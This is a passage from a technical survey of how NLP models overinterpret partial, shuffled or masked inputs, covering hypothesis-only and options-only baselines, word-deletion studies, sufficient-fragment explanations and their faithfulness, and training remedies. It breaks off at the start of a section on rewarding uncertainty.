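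Niven and Kao then added a copy of every example with the claim negated. If the claim is that you should not take an umbrella, "it is good to get wet" becomes the right warrant. Every warrant is now right once and wrong once, so a model cannot find the answer from the warrants alone, even if no one has identified the cues in them. BERT's best result fell to 53 percent and its average to 50, which is chance. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. This seems fair for a model trained on only 1,210 examples, but it is little evidence of what a model could learn from more data.

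### Why a failed baseline does not prove a dataset clean

Dataset makers sometimes treat a partial-input baseline that scores near chance as proof that their data contain no such cues. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that this is a mistake. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the combination gives the label:

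| Premise code | Hypothesis code B | Hypothesis code D | Hypothesis code F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Given only A, or any other single code word, each label has a probability of one third. Given A and B, entailment is certain. In a dataset of only these codes, baselines that receive one sentence can do no better than chance, while a model that receives both can score 100 percent without understanding anything.

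They also found a real case. A BERT model that received only SNLI hypotheses was right 70.1 percent of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6 percent, about 15 percent of the way to a perfect score. In one example, adding "camera" to the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" changed the model's answer from entailment to contradiction, which was correct. The most similar training examples included captions of children smiling at a camera, paired with hypotheses in which a child was crying. The noun looks useless in this one example, but the connection is easy to see when the training captions are listed together.

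### Scrambled sentences

Shuffling words is another way to destroy meaning without using a model. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) did this in *Out of Order* with tasks from GLUE, a popular collection of language-understanding tests. They trained classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, kept only test examples that a classifier had labeled correctly, and balanced the two classes. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. A classifier that rejected every scrambled sentence by giving the negative label would therefore keep 50 percent of its correct predictions. In a second test, they swapped only two nouns in the sentence.

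| Task | Decision | Kept after shuffling (%) | Kept after noun swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable? | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| RTE | Does one text follow from another? | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| QQP | Are two questions duplicates? | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| QNLI | Does the text answer the question? | 89.4 | 94.3 |

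On every task except CoLA, which tests grammar, the models kept about 75 to 90 percent of their correct predictions when the words were shuffled, and their average confidence fell by only about two percentage points. They could therefore use word order, but most of their correct predictions did not depend on it.

A model can still classify a shuffled film review because a word like "thrilling" is good evidence of a positive review in any position. A person would also use that word as evidence. Pham and colleagues took reviews that a RoBERTa classifier labeled correctly in all five shuffled versions and looked up the most important word of each in a list of positive and negative words. The review was always positive when that word was on the positive list, and it was negative 94.4 percent of the time when the word was on the negative list.

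Ignoring swapped nouns is harder to justify. In one example, "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" becomes "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" A model that still labels this a duplicate of a question about marijuana and cancer is matching words. Pham and colleagues found that 15 of RoBERTa's 144 attention heads, the components that relate words to each other, linked similar words in the question and the answer. Switching off those 15 heads cut accuracy on the selected QNLI examples from 100 to 75.5 percent, while switching off 15 random heads cut it to 97.0 percent.

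Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, tried nine ways of making text incoherent, including sorting the words alphabetically, reversing them and dropping the half that mattered least to the model. Crowd workers judged about 94 percent of the shuffled sentences to be incomprehensible, compared with 8 percent of the originals. On MNLI, where random guessing among three labels would give 33 percent agreement, RoBERTa gave 79.4 percent of the shuffled examples the same label as the originals, and 69.4 percent of those with half the words dropped. Its average confidence across the transformations was 94.6 percent on MNLI and 99.1 percent on film reviews.

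People did far worse, labeling 35 percent of the transformed sentence pairs correctly, compared with 77 percent of the original pairs. But the 35 percent is an average that weights all nine transformations equally, and two of them replace the hypothesis with words copied from the premise, so the original label no longer fits those pairs. The average therefore doesn't show how well people handle sentences that are merely shuffled.

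The same study trained RoBERTa only on shuffled text and tested it on normal sentences. The model got 84.6 percent right on MNLI, compared with 87.3 percent after ordinary training. This result is easier to interpret than the retraining test on fragments, because a random shuffle cannot encode a model's prediction. It shows that the unordered words contain nearly all the information the model needs for its score. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use the wrong kind of evidence. The result doesn't establish that, since the words of a sentence reveal much of what it is about even when their order is lost.

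### Sentences without nouns or verbs

In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) removed words instead of moving them. In each experiment, they deleted every word of one class, such as nouns, verbs or pronouns, from the training data, the test data or both. They tested RoBERTa with eight word classes on eight GLUE tasks, for a total of 192 experiments. The table shows accuracy on some of the tasks.

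| Task | Full text | No nouns in test | No nouns in training or test | No verbs in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.9 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 77.6 |
| QNLI | 92.6 | 71.0 | 82.0 | 87.4 |
| MRPC | 88.7 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 85.5 |
| SST-2 | 94.6 | 87.3 | 88.8 | 89.3 |
| RTE | 70.0 | 53.8 | 47.3 | 65.7 |

Removing the nouns reduced accuracy much more than the results from shuffling the words had suggested. The models clearly use content words, and on RTE they retained little predictive ability without them. On MRPC, by contrast, the remaining words were still enough to classify most sentence pairs correctly. Of these correctly classified pairs, 76 percent still had a word in one sentence and a paraphrase of it in the other.

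RoBERTa may also have filled in some of the missing words. When only the first verb in an MRPC sentence was hidden, it predicted that verb correctly 66.4 percent of the time. When all the other verbs were missing too, it was still correct 31.1 percent of the time, so text that looks like nonsense can contain enough information to reconstruct part of what is missing.

### Answer options without the question

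Researchers can test a large language model on partial input by leaving the question out of the prompt, without training a new model. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models a few solved examples and only the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the models did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. LLaMA-2 scored 58.5 percent on HellaSwag, where people wrote the right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones. LLaMA-2 may have been able to tell them apart by style alone.

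The researchers tested several explanations. If the models had memorised the answer letters, they should have reliably picked the correct letter even when all four options were identical or blank, but they did not. The models scored lower on ARC, a set of school science questions, and on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, when they judged each option separately, so they probably compared the options with each other. Having the models invent a question to fit the options and then answer it worked about as well as the options-only prompt on both benchmarks. In 42 percent of the 43 ARC cases where LLaMA-2 invented an answerable question and picked the right answer, its question had the same meaning as the original. These explanations did not account for all of the models' accuracy.

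Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with twelve newer models, many of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. GPT-5 chose the right option on ARC 55.7 percent of the time without seeing the question. Reasoning improved options-only accuracy in just 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers read 180 reasoning texts from three models and found some shallow tricks, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, noticed what the options had in common or guessed the question. When models guessed the question on ARC, their guess matched the original 83 percent of the time if they picked the right answer, compared with 9 percent if they picked a wrong one.

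This difference does not prove that guessing the question led to the right answer. A model might pick an option because of some cue and then invent a question to fit that option. If the option is right, the invented question is more likely to resemble the real one. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, although none of the guesses matched an original word for word.

Changing the options gives better evidence about individual cases. One question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that did not belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

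*From Small to Large* (2026) suggests that guessing the question explains only part of current models' success. It tested twelve models on medical benchmarks and found that the strongest could reconstruct about 25 percent of the questions from the four options. Models scored about as well on the questions they could not reconstruct as they did overall. Removing the options but keeping the question lowered average accuracy on three of the benchmarks from 82.3 to 50.9 percent. Much of that drop may simply reflect that recognising an answer is easier than producing one, as it is for people.

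How a model succeeds without the question also matters for judging a benchmark. *BenchMarker* (2026), a tool for finding flawed questions, looks for shortcuts by having three language models answer from the options alone. Questions that models can answer this way are also much easier for them in the normal test. However, models are slightly less accurate on the questions that the tool flags for shortcuts than on the rest. Counting every options-only success as a shortcut would therefore change the conclusion about how much shortcuts inflate scores.

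These results don't show that models ignore the question when they have it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built a set of 820 questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but different right answers, so a model that used only the options would score 50 percent. Twelve models ranked almost the same on this set as on the original questions, with a rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) of about 0.9. No model ranked high mainly because of the options, though the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on them to a similar degree.

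### Nameable cues, sound inference and patterns nobody can state

A model that does well on partial or scrambled text may be using a cue that people can recognize once it is pointed out, reasoning soundly from the text that remains, or relying on a pattern that nobody can describe. The third case is the most troubling form of overinterpretation.

The evidence is strongest for cues that can be named, which are not limited to single words. In FN+, one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues studied, many false hypotheses were ungrammatical because a program had swapped in an unsuitable word, as in "That is the way the system creations". Of 50 sentences that the model correctly labeled as entailed, 88 percent were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of 50 that it correctly labeled as not entailed. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024)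 found cues in hypotheses written by language models, not just in those written by crowd workers. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) used single words and negation to predict which SNLI hypotheses would make a hypothesis-only model confident, with more than 78 percent accuracy.

It is also well established that models can draw sound inferences from partial text. SPR, another of the ten datasets, asks whether statements such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient" follow from a text. Anyone can answer these without the text. The hypothesis-only model got 86.6 percent right, compared with 80.6 percent for the best published system that used both the text and the statement. The dataset is therefore a weak test of inference between two texts, but the model's answers have a good basis.

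The evidence that models use patterns nobody can state consists of correct predictions that known cues don't explain. After removing nouns from the film reviews, Talman and colleagues used a word list to look for the remaining sentiment. The list found the right sentiment in 383 of the 761 reviews that RoBERTa had classified correctly. When they also removed adjectives, it did so in only 125 of 672. Some of the other 547 may still contain sentiment that people could read, because a word list misses irony, phrases and any word its makers left out. RoBERTa may also have classified some of them correctly by chance, since guessing between two classes would get about half of all reviews right. BERT's score on the warrants in the argument test is also largely unexplained, because "not" accounts for little of it and balancing removed the other cues without identifying them.

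Some of these remaining signals may be hard to name but still possible to inspect. If a model adds up weak evidence from a dozen common words, a researcher can list each word with its probability, but no reader could weigh them all while looking at a sentence.

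## Does confidence on a fragment show how the model treats the whole text?

Nearly all the experiments so far gave the model something other than ordinary text, but users send complete questions and reviews. Findings about fragments therefore matter mainly for what they reveal about how models treat complete texts. A model that is confident when it receives only "did" may not have relied on "did" in the full question, though that is the usual inference. It may have made its decision for other reasons when it had the whole text, or its confidence on the fragment may only be a reaction to a strange input.

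### Words that suffice and words that the model needed

Suppose a model determines whether a review is positive by checking for two words, "but" and "superb", and the review contains both. The model could use an OR rule, where either word is enough, or an AND rule, where both are required.

| Words the model receives | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| but, superb | positive | positive |
| superb | positive | not positive |
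| but | positive | not positive |
| neither | not positive | not positive |

Under the AND rule, the inference holds. The only sufficient fragment contains both words, and deleting either one from the review changes the prediction, so the model did rely on "but". Under the OR rule, "but" is sufficient alone, yet deleting it from the review does not change the prediction because "superb" is still there. The fragment {but} mainly shows how the model would treat a different review with "but" and no praise. That is a fault if such reviews occur, but the word "but" did not decide this review's label.

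*The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2020) studies such cases with small rule-based models. One scores a text 0.9 if it contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 if it contains "nice", otherwise 0.6 if it contains "good", and otherwise 0. For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", it returns 0.7 because of "nice". With a threshold of 0.6, the sufficient input subsets procedure would return {nice} and then {good}, although the model never checked for "good" when it scored the full text.

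Camburu and colleagues think two explanations are defensible here. One names only "nice", and the other also credits "good", because the model would have relied on it if "nice" had been absent. If the model gave only a label, positive for any score of at least 0.6, its output would match an OR rule on every possible text, so no experiment on inputs and outputs could settle whether it had used "good".

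Another of their examples gives a stronger reason to doubt the inference. A model rates the taste of a beer by linking each opinion word to the nearest aspect, such as taste or smell. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" belongs to the smell. If the first "amazing" and "smell" are removed, the nearest remaining aspect is "Tastes", so "Tastes" and the second "amazing" form a sufficient fragment. The model links both opinion words correctly in the full review, and it links the second "amazing" to taste only because words were removed.

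Fragments can also leave out words that the model used. A third model adds up the scores for all aspects of a beer. An amazing appearance counts 1, a good smell 0.6 and a bad taste −0.6, for a total of 1. The smell and taste scores cancel out, so the minimal fragment is "amazing appearance", even though the model used both.

A complementary test is to remove the fragment from the full text and measure how far confidence falls. If the fragment is sufficient alone and removing it also changes the prediction, there is much stronger evidence that the model relies on it. If the prediction doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may have a second cue. Hase and colleagues searched for the words whose removal most lowered BERT's confidence. Averaged over removals of 5 to 50 percent of the text, their best search lowered confidence by 88 percentage points on SNLI but by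 only 38 on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. On FEVER, they removed words only from the source documents, not from the claims. The drop may be smaller there because the documents often contain the evidence more than once, or because the claim alone is often enough for the model.

### Overconfidence as a rival explanation

Feng and colleagues explained their reading model's answer to "did" by saying that the model was overconfident on inputs unlike its training data and had no way to abstain. They did not conclude that it had found a hidden signal in the word.

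Their best illustration is the full reduction path for the question about the Broncos. The model's answer is "Stanford University" throughout, and the two numbers are its confidence in the first and last words of that answer.

| Question | First word | Last word | Removed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
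| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

The first word removal is better evidence of how the model treats the full question than the last. A question missing one noun is still close to an ordinary question, so the model's confidence is hard to explain by the strangeness of the input. "Broncos" had the lowest gradient-based importance of any word in the complete question, even though it is the only word that identifies the team. A heatmap that left it unhighlighted would therefore reflect the model accurately, and Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the model rather than the explanation method.

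The model may still have based its answer on the passage's wording. In the passage, the Broncos "practiced at Stanford University", while the Panthers "used the San Jose State practice facility". The question's verb matches the sentence about the Broncos more closely, so a model that looks for a place after a matching verb would find the right answer without the team's name. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the full question would be a good test of this. If the answer stayed the same, the model would not have used the name even in a normal question.

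Feng and colleagues concluded that developers need training objectives that take uncertainty into account, because versions of the model saved early in training behaved much like the final one. But that similarity does not show whether the model is overconfident or responding to a real signal, since a model could learn to match verbs in its first pass through the data and keep doing it.

The standard correction for overconfidence would not help. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by a constant $T$ before the softmax:

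$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Developers choose $T$ on held-out examples so that confidence matches accuracy overall. Feng and colleagues point out that this adjusts the whole distribution of confidence but does not correct the confidence on particular inputs, such as fragments.

Suppose a model with two classes gives the winning class a logit lead of 3.0 on a full text and 3.5 on a fragment. Its confidence is 0.95 on the text and 0.97 on the fragment. Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ lowers these to 0.82 and 0.85, so the model is still more confident on the fragment. Temperature scaling never changes which class wins. With two classes, it also preserves the order in which input reduction removes words, so input reduction would return the same fragments.

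### Why importance shifts along the path

Many heatmaps assume that a model behaves almost linearly near the input, so that each word makes its own contribution. Feng and colleagues found that deleting the least important word often left the prediction almost unchanged but abruptly rearranged the importance of the remaining words, as with "advertisement" in the QuickBooks question. They call this change in the explanation second-order sensitivity, as distinct from first-order sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes a little.

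A smooth version of the OR rule has this property. If $a$ and $b$ are 1 when the two words are present and 0 when they are absent, then

$$f(a,b) = a + b - ab, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = 1 - b$$

While both words are present, $b = 1$ and the importance of $a$ is zero. Once the other word is removed, the importance of $a$ rises to 1, although the output has not changed. "Advertisement" moved in the opposite direction, from most to least important, as if it had mattered only because of a word that was now missing.

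A word that remains at the end of a reduction path may have had little importance in the original text. Feng and colleagues argue that removing words step by step can reveal problems that a single heatmap would miss, because some appear only after several words are gone. But the importance scores reveal less about the original text as more words are removed.

### The out-of-distribution objection

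A review with 95 percent of its words masked is unlike anything in a normal training set, so researchers call it out-of-distribution. Many researchers have objected that when a model's confidence changes on such a text, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the odd format caused the change.

Hase and colleagues think this version of the objection is weak because, for a given trained model, replacing the words did change the output, and the cause is unambiguous. Asking what would have happened if masked texts had been normal is asking about a different model, trained on different data.

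In their own objection, Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to describe what a model has learned from data about the meaning of words. On inputs unlike its training data, a model's output also depends on its random starting weights, training settings and prior biases. An explanation built from such outputs therefore gives people a different kind of information than they expect, a problem Hase and colleagues call social misalignment.

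Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with the mask token and compares the two predictions. Because each input is a single word, masking it always leaves only the mask token. This input never occurs in the training data, so the model could not have learned from the data what to predict for it, yet every word's measured importance depends on that prediction.

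The argument applies directly to a fragment surrounded by masks, but it does not establish how large the effect is. Random starting weights cannot explain everything, because the reading models that Longpre and colleagues trained with different seeds kept similar words far more often than expected by chance.

### Does a more natural replacement help?

One reply is to fill the gaps with plausible words. A method called input marginalization has BERT suggest replacements $w$ for a missing word and averages the classifier's predictions, weighting each by its probability:

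$$\sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i}) \, f(x_{-i}, w)$$

The method's developers had reported that it explains classifiers better than simpler ways of replacing words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, reproduced that result but found that it depended on how the test removed words. The test used BERT, as the method does, to replace the words that an explanation ranked highest, then measured how far confidence fell. When they deleted those words instead, an explanation based on deletion scored better. In the table, lower numbers are better.

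| Dataset | How the test removes words | Explanation by deletion | Explanation by marginalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | deletion | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| SST-2 | replacement by BERT | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| e-SNLI | deletion | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| e-SNLI | replacement by BERT | 0.333 | 0.282 |

In each case, the explanation that removed words the same way as the test scored better. Pham and colleagues note that sufficiency scores can, in principle, have the same bias. A search that masks words with the average embedding will look very good on a test that also uses the average embedding.

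Plausible replacements can also hide a word's importance. In "hot air balloons", BERT predicts "hot" with a probability of 0.9997, so the average is almost entirely the prediction for the original text, and "hot" appears unimportant whatever the classifier. Pham and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights three times, and the score stayed near zero. On four other measures, they found no evidence that marginalization was better than deletion. Natural replacements did improve LIME on measures that retrain the classifier, perhaps because LIME removes about half the words at once and so produces much stranger texts. When Hase and colleagues compared masks, marginalization often left a classifier more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the best alternative. Even when a text looks normal, the new words can mislead a model if they carry information of their own.

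The choice still matters for newer models. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested explanations of seven language models, most with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20 percent of tokens that each explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, excluding tokens that indicate a label. They then compared the result with 50 random selections of the same size. An explanation's win rate is the share of random selections it beats.

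For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, explanations based on attention won 86.4 percent of the time with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement, which is worse than random. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate rose from 71.3 percent with deletion to 91.8 percent with replacement. The choice of method moved the win rate across 55 percent, the level that Basu and Chakraborty require for positive evidence, in only 5 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. They recommend reporting both methods and trusting a result more when the two agree. This advice would also suit fragments, because researchers usually extract and test them with a single kind of mask.

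### Models that know masked text

A more thorough reply is to train the model on masked text, so that such text resembles its training data. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every example to the training batches, with the same label and a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens still visible. This lowered accuracy on normal text by an average of 0.7 percentage points. On masked text, models trained this way were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the differences between kinds of mask almost disappeared.

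This training also makes confidence on a fragment easier to interpret. If the visible words carry no information about the label, the model minimises its loss by assigning each class a probability equal to its overall frequency. It can learn to be confident on a fragment only if such fragments tend to come from texts of one class. Jethani and colleagues' evaluator uses the same principle, but it is a separate model, and Hase and colleagues object that it may not reflect how the original model works.

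Training on masked text changed the results on SNLI considerably. For ordinary BERT models, random search found fragments on which confidence was 1.5 points higher than on the full text. For models trained on masked text, confidence on the best fragments from the same search was 15.4 points lower than on the full text. Sufficient fragments on SNLI were therefore easy to find partly because the ordinary models were unfamiliar with masked text. On most of the other datasets, the training changed sufficiency little, so unfamiliar masks do not generally explain why short fragments suffice.

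Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed the idea further in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. Pre-training usually masks only 12 or 15 percent of tokens, and a model may lose its ability to interpret the mask token during fine-tuning. They therefore left half of each fine-tuning batch unmasked and masked the other half at rates drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 percent.

They also checked whether masked test examples were familiar to the model by comparing its internal activations on those examples with its activations on randomly masked validation examples. This check can detect a difference but cannot prove that there is none. Across 16 datasets, explanations that work by masking words became consistently more faithful, meaning that they better identified words whose removal hurt the model's performance.

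Madsen and colleagues prefer this to retraining a model after removing words. Retraining takes a lot of computation, can leak the correct label and measures a different model from the one in question. Their approach avoids the last problem only if developers train the model this way from the start. Anyone studying an existing classifier would have to retrain it first, and the new version might rely on different words.

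### Stricter meanings of "sufficient"

So far, a fragment has counted as sufficient if the model keeps its prediction under one fixed mask. Bassan and colleagues call this baseline sufficiency and distinguish it from two stricter notions. Let $\bar{S}$ be the words outside the fragment and $z$ a set of replacements for them.

| Notion | Requirement | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The prediction stays the same for one fixed $z$, such as all mask tokens | Holds for that mask only |
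| Probabilistic | The prediction stays the same with high probability when $z$ comes from a chosen distribution | Holds for most of the completions that the distribution makes likely |
| Robust | The prediction stays the same for every $z$ in a chosen set | Holds without exception inside the set |

The stricter notions of sufficiency can reveal the artefact in the beer example. "Tastes" and the second "amazing" are sufficient when everything else is blank, but not when the first "amazing" can change to "horrible" while "smell" stays in place. The stricter notions do not solve the problem of the OR rule. If either "but" or "superb" is always enough for a positive prediction, "but" passes all three tests even in a review that the model would have classified as positive without it.

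### High probability over likely texts

Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, use a model of the data to fill in the missing features with realistic values. The chance that the decision stays the same, which they call the same-decision probability, is intractable to compute exactly for most models and does not reflect whether a prediction is barely or overwhelmingly positive. They therefore search for the fragment with the highest expected prediction, which is the average output over all completions, weighted by their likelihood.

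The expected prediction $E$ also gives a lower bound on the same-decision probability $q$. Suppose the model calls an input positive when its output is at least $t$, and its output can never exceed $U$ once the fragment is fixed. A share $1-q$ of the completions then has outputs below $t$, and the rest have outputs of at most $U$, so

$$E < t(1-q) + Uq \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{E-t}{U-t}$$

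With $t = 0.5$, $U = 1$ and $E = 0.9$, the decision stays the same for more than 80 percent of likely completions.

Wang and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, a popular method that searches for fragments that preserve a prediction with high probability when the other features change at random. On handwritten 3s and 5s, they set Anchors to a target probability of 0.95. When they used realistic completions instead of random changes, the Anchors fragments preserved the decision only 66 percent of the time on average. Fragments of the same size from their own method preserved it 86 percent of the time, and ten pixels were enough for 99 percent.

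The gap was not universal. On Adult, a dataset with only 11 features after three were removed, Anchors reached 98 percent. Guaranteeing the prediction without exception took 39 percent of Adult's features on average, while guaranteeing it with a probability of 0.95 took 18 percent. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that fragments with a probabilistic guarantee can be arbitrarily smaller than those with a strict one.

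These experiments used decision forests, for which expected predictions are easy to compute. For text, a language model would have to supply the likely completions, and the guarantee would be only as good as its estimate of what people write. If the language model nearly always completed "hot" to "hot air balloons", the fragment could pass the test because of the restored words rather than "hot" itself.

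### Every replacement in a set

La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, required proof that the model's prediction stays the same when the words outside a fragment vary within set limits. For each of those words, the limits were the smallest box containing its $k$ nearest words in the model's embedding space. A verification program had to prove that no combination of points in these boxes changes the prediction. Among the fragments that passed, they looked for the one that minimized a chosen measure, such as the number of words.

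The boxes have to be fairly small. If every replacement were allowed, the only robust fragment would usually be the whole text. When the set was instead a ball around each embedding, this already happened at a radius of 0.1 for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings". A robust fragment is guaranteed to be robust only to the replacements in the chosen set, so readers need to know what the set contains.

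La Malfa and colleagues used the method to check fragments from Anchors, which had average precisions between 0.971 and 0.996, meaning that the prediction nearly always stayed the same under the random changes Anchors tried. Yet in each of the four combinations of network and dataset, at most 12.5 percent of the fragments were robust, and in one combination none were. Anchors does not guarantee robustness, but the result shows that a fragment can have high precision without being robust.

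Many of the robust fragments made sense, although weaker classifiers sometimes needed words such as "film" and "and". In one review, every robust fragment contained part of a proper name, which means that some allowed change to the name alone would alter the prediction, even though the name should not have mattered. Finding only that the name was enough for the prediction would not have shown this. Another network classified "This one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" as negative, and its fragment included "not". The experiments covered 40 texts of up to 100 words and used small networks that are very different from current language models.

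This work is limited in scale because it requires so much computation. Even checking whether one fragment is robust is hard, and Bassan and colleagues proved that finding the smallest robust or probabilistic fragment belongs to classes of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete ones. Newer work often looks for special cases or weaker goals. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026), which studies networks that process each feature separately, distinguishes the smallest sufficient fragment from one that contains no smaller sufficient fragment. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) extends the probabilistic definition to whole models by averaging over inputs, so that a set of features counts as sufficient if fixing their values usually determines the prediction.

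### Networks that select their own fragments

Sufficient subset training, which Bassan and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds the search into the model. The network has two outputs: its prediction and a number between 0 and 1 for every word. Words with a number of at least 0.5 form the fragment. The network then processes the text a second time with the other words masked, and training minimises

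$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions on the full text. The second penalises predictions on the fragment that differ from those on the full text, and the third penalises large fragments. The constants $\lambda$ and $\xi$ set the balance between the terms. Developers can fill the gaps with a fixed mask, random values or replacements that an attack picks in order to change the prediction, depending on which notion of sufficiency they want.

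For text, Bassan and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB film reviews and on SNLI, filling the gaps with either mask tokens or random words. The table compares the fragments from these networks with those found by searches on ordinary BERT models. "Kept" is the percentage of test examples for which the fragment preserved the prediction, and sizes are percentages of the text.

| Method | IMDB size | Kept, mask tokens | Kept, random words | SNLI size | Kept, mask tokens | Kept, random words |
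|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1 | 39.6 | 89.1 | 10.0 | 40.2 | 35.2 |
| Sufficient input subsets | 22.6 | 97.9 | 89.0 | 12.7 | 49.3 | 44.8 |
| Trained with mask tokens | 29.0 | 98.1 | – | 39.0 | 95.9 | – |
| Trained with random words | 49.7 | – | 95.7 | 53.7 | – | 95.4 |

The trained networks produced a fragment in about a thousandth of a second, compared with 15 to 23 seconds for the sufficient input subsets procedure. Their accuracy on normal text fell by less than one percentage point. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as usual.

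The improvement in sufficiency is harder to judge. On IMDB with mask tokens, it was only 0.2 percentage points. On SNLI it was large, but the trained network kept three times as much of the text, and larger fragments are more likely to be sufficient. The 49.3 percent figure for sufficient input subsets is strange, because that procedure accepts a fragment only after checking that the model stays confident on it. Perhaps the search used a different mask from the test, or examples without a fragment counted as failures.

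The fragments from training with random words contain almost exactly half of each text, and the choice of words may be arbitrary. In an experiment on handwritten digits, Bassan and colleagues found that fragments approached 50 percent of the input when the penalty on size was close to zero. They attributed this to the threshold of 0.5, which left an arbitrary half of the input selected from the start of training. However, their published text examples include sensible phrases such as "wandering off the TV".

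The network also learns to select words and to classify the selection at the same time, so it could learn a code in which the choice of words reveals the label. Jethani and colleagues warned about this kind of leakage. None of the three terms rewards words that people can read, so a small and perfectly sufficient fragment could still be gibberish.

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) applies self-explaining networks to predictions about business processes, using fragments that must preserve a prediction with high probability. Other recent work searches inside the network for a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour. The OR problem returns there, since several different sets can often reproduce the same behaviour. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to recover all the minimal sets instead of just one, which would at least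 make the redundancy visible.

### Should the explanation of a bad model make sense?

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper, argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would need to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. It also warns against measuring faithfulness by how much an explanation helps users. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works.

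Basu and Chakraborty found no correlation between how well explanations matched the words that people had marked and how they scored on faithfulness. They tested three models on e-SNLI, with about 400 examples each, so they could have missed a weak correlation. Their result supports the argument by Carter and colleagues that a faithful explanation of a bad model should look like nonsense.

A faithful explanation of a bad model may look like nonsense, but a nonsensical explanation does not show that the model is bad, because a bad explanation of a good model can look the same. An unfamiliar mask can produce nonsense, and so can a search that tries many fragments and keeps the shortest. In the taste example, the model had read the review correctly and the fragment was still misleading. Dismissing every odd fragment as an artefact would therefore hide real faults in the model, while accepting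 them all as faithful would hide faults in the explanation method.

A yes-or-no judgment of whether a method is faithful may also be too crude. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* therefore proposes measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input. A method could be reliable enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, where the evidence is often in single words, and still fail for answering questions about a passage.

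## Can training reduce overinterpretation?

In 2018, Feng and colleagues attributed overinterpretation mainly to training that never encourages uncertainty. To fix this, they showed the model fragments during training and rewarded uncertain predictions. Most later remedies also try to change how a model responds to incomplete or damaged inputs. Few of the experiments tested whether the remedies also change how the model processes complete texts.

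### Rewarding uncertainty on fragments

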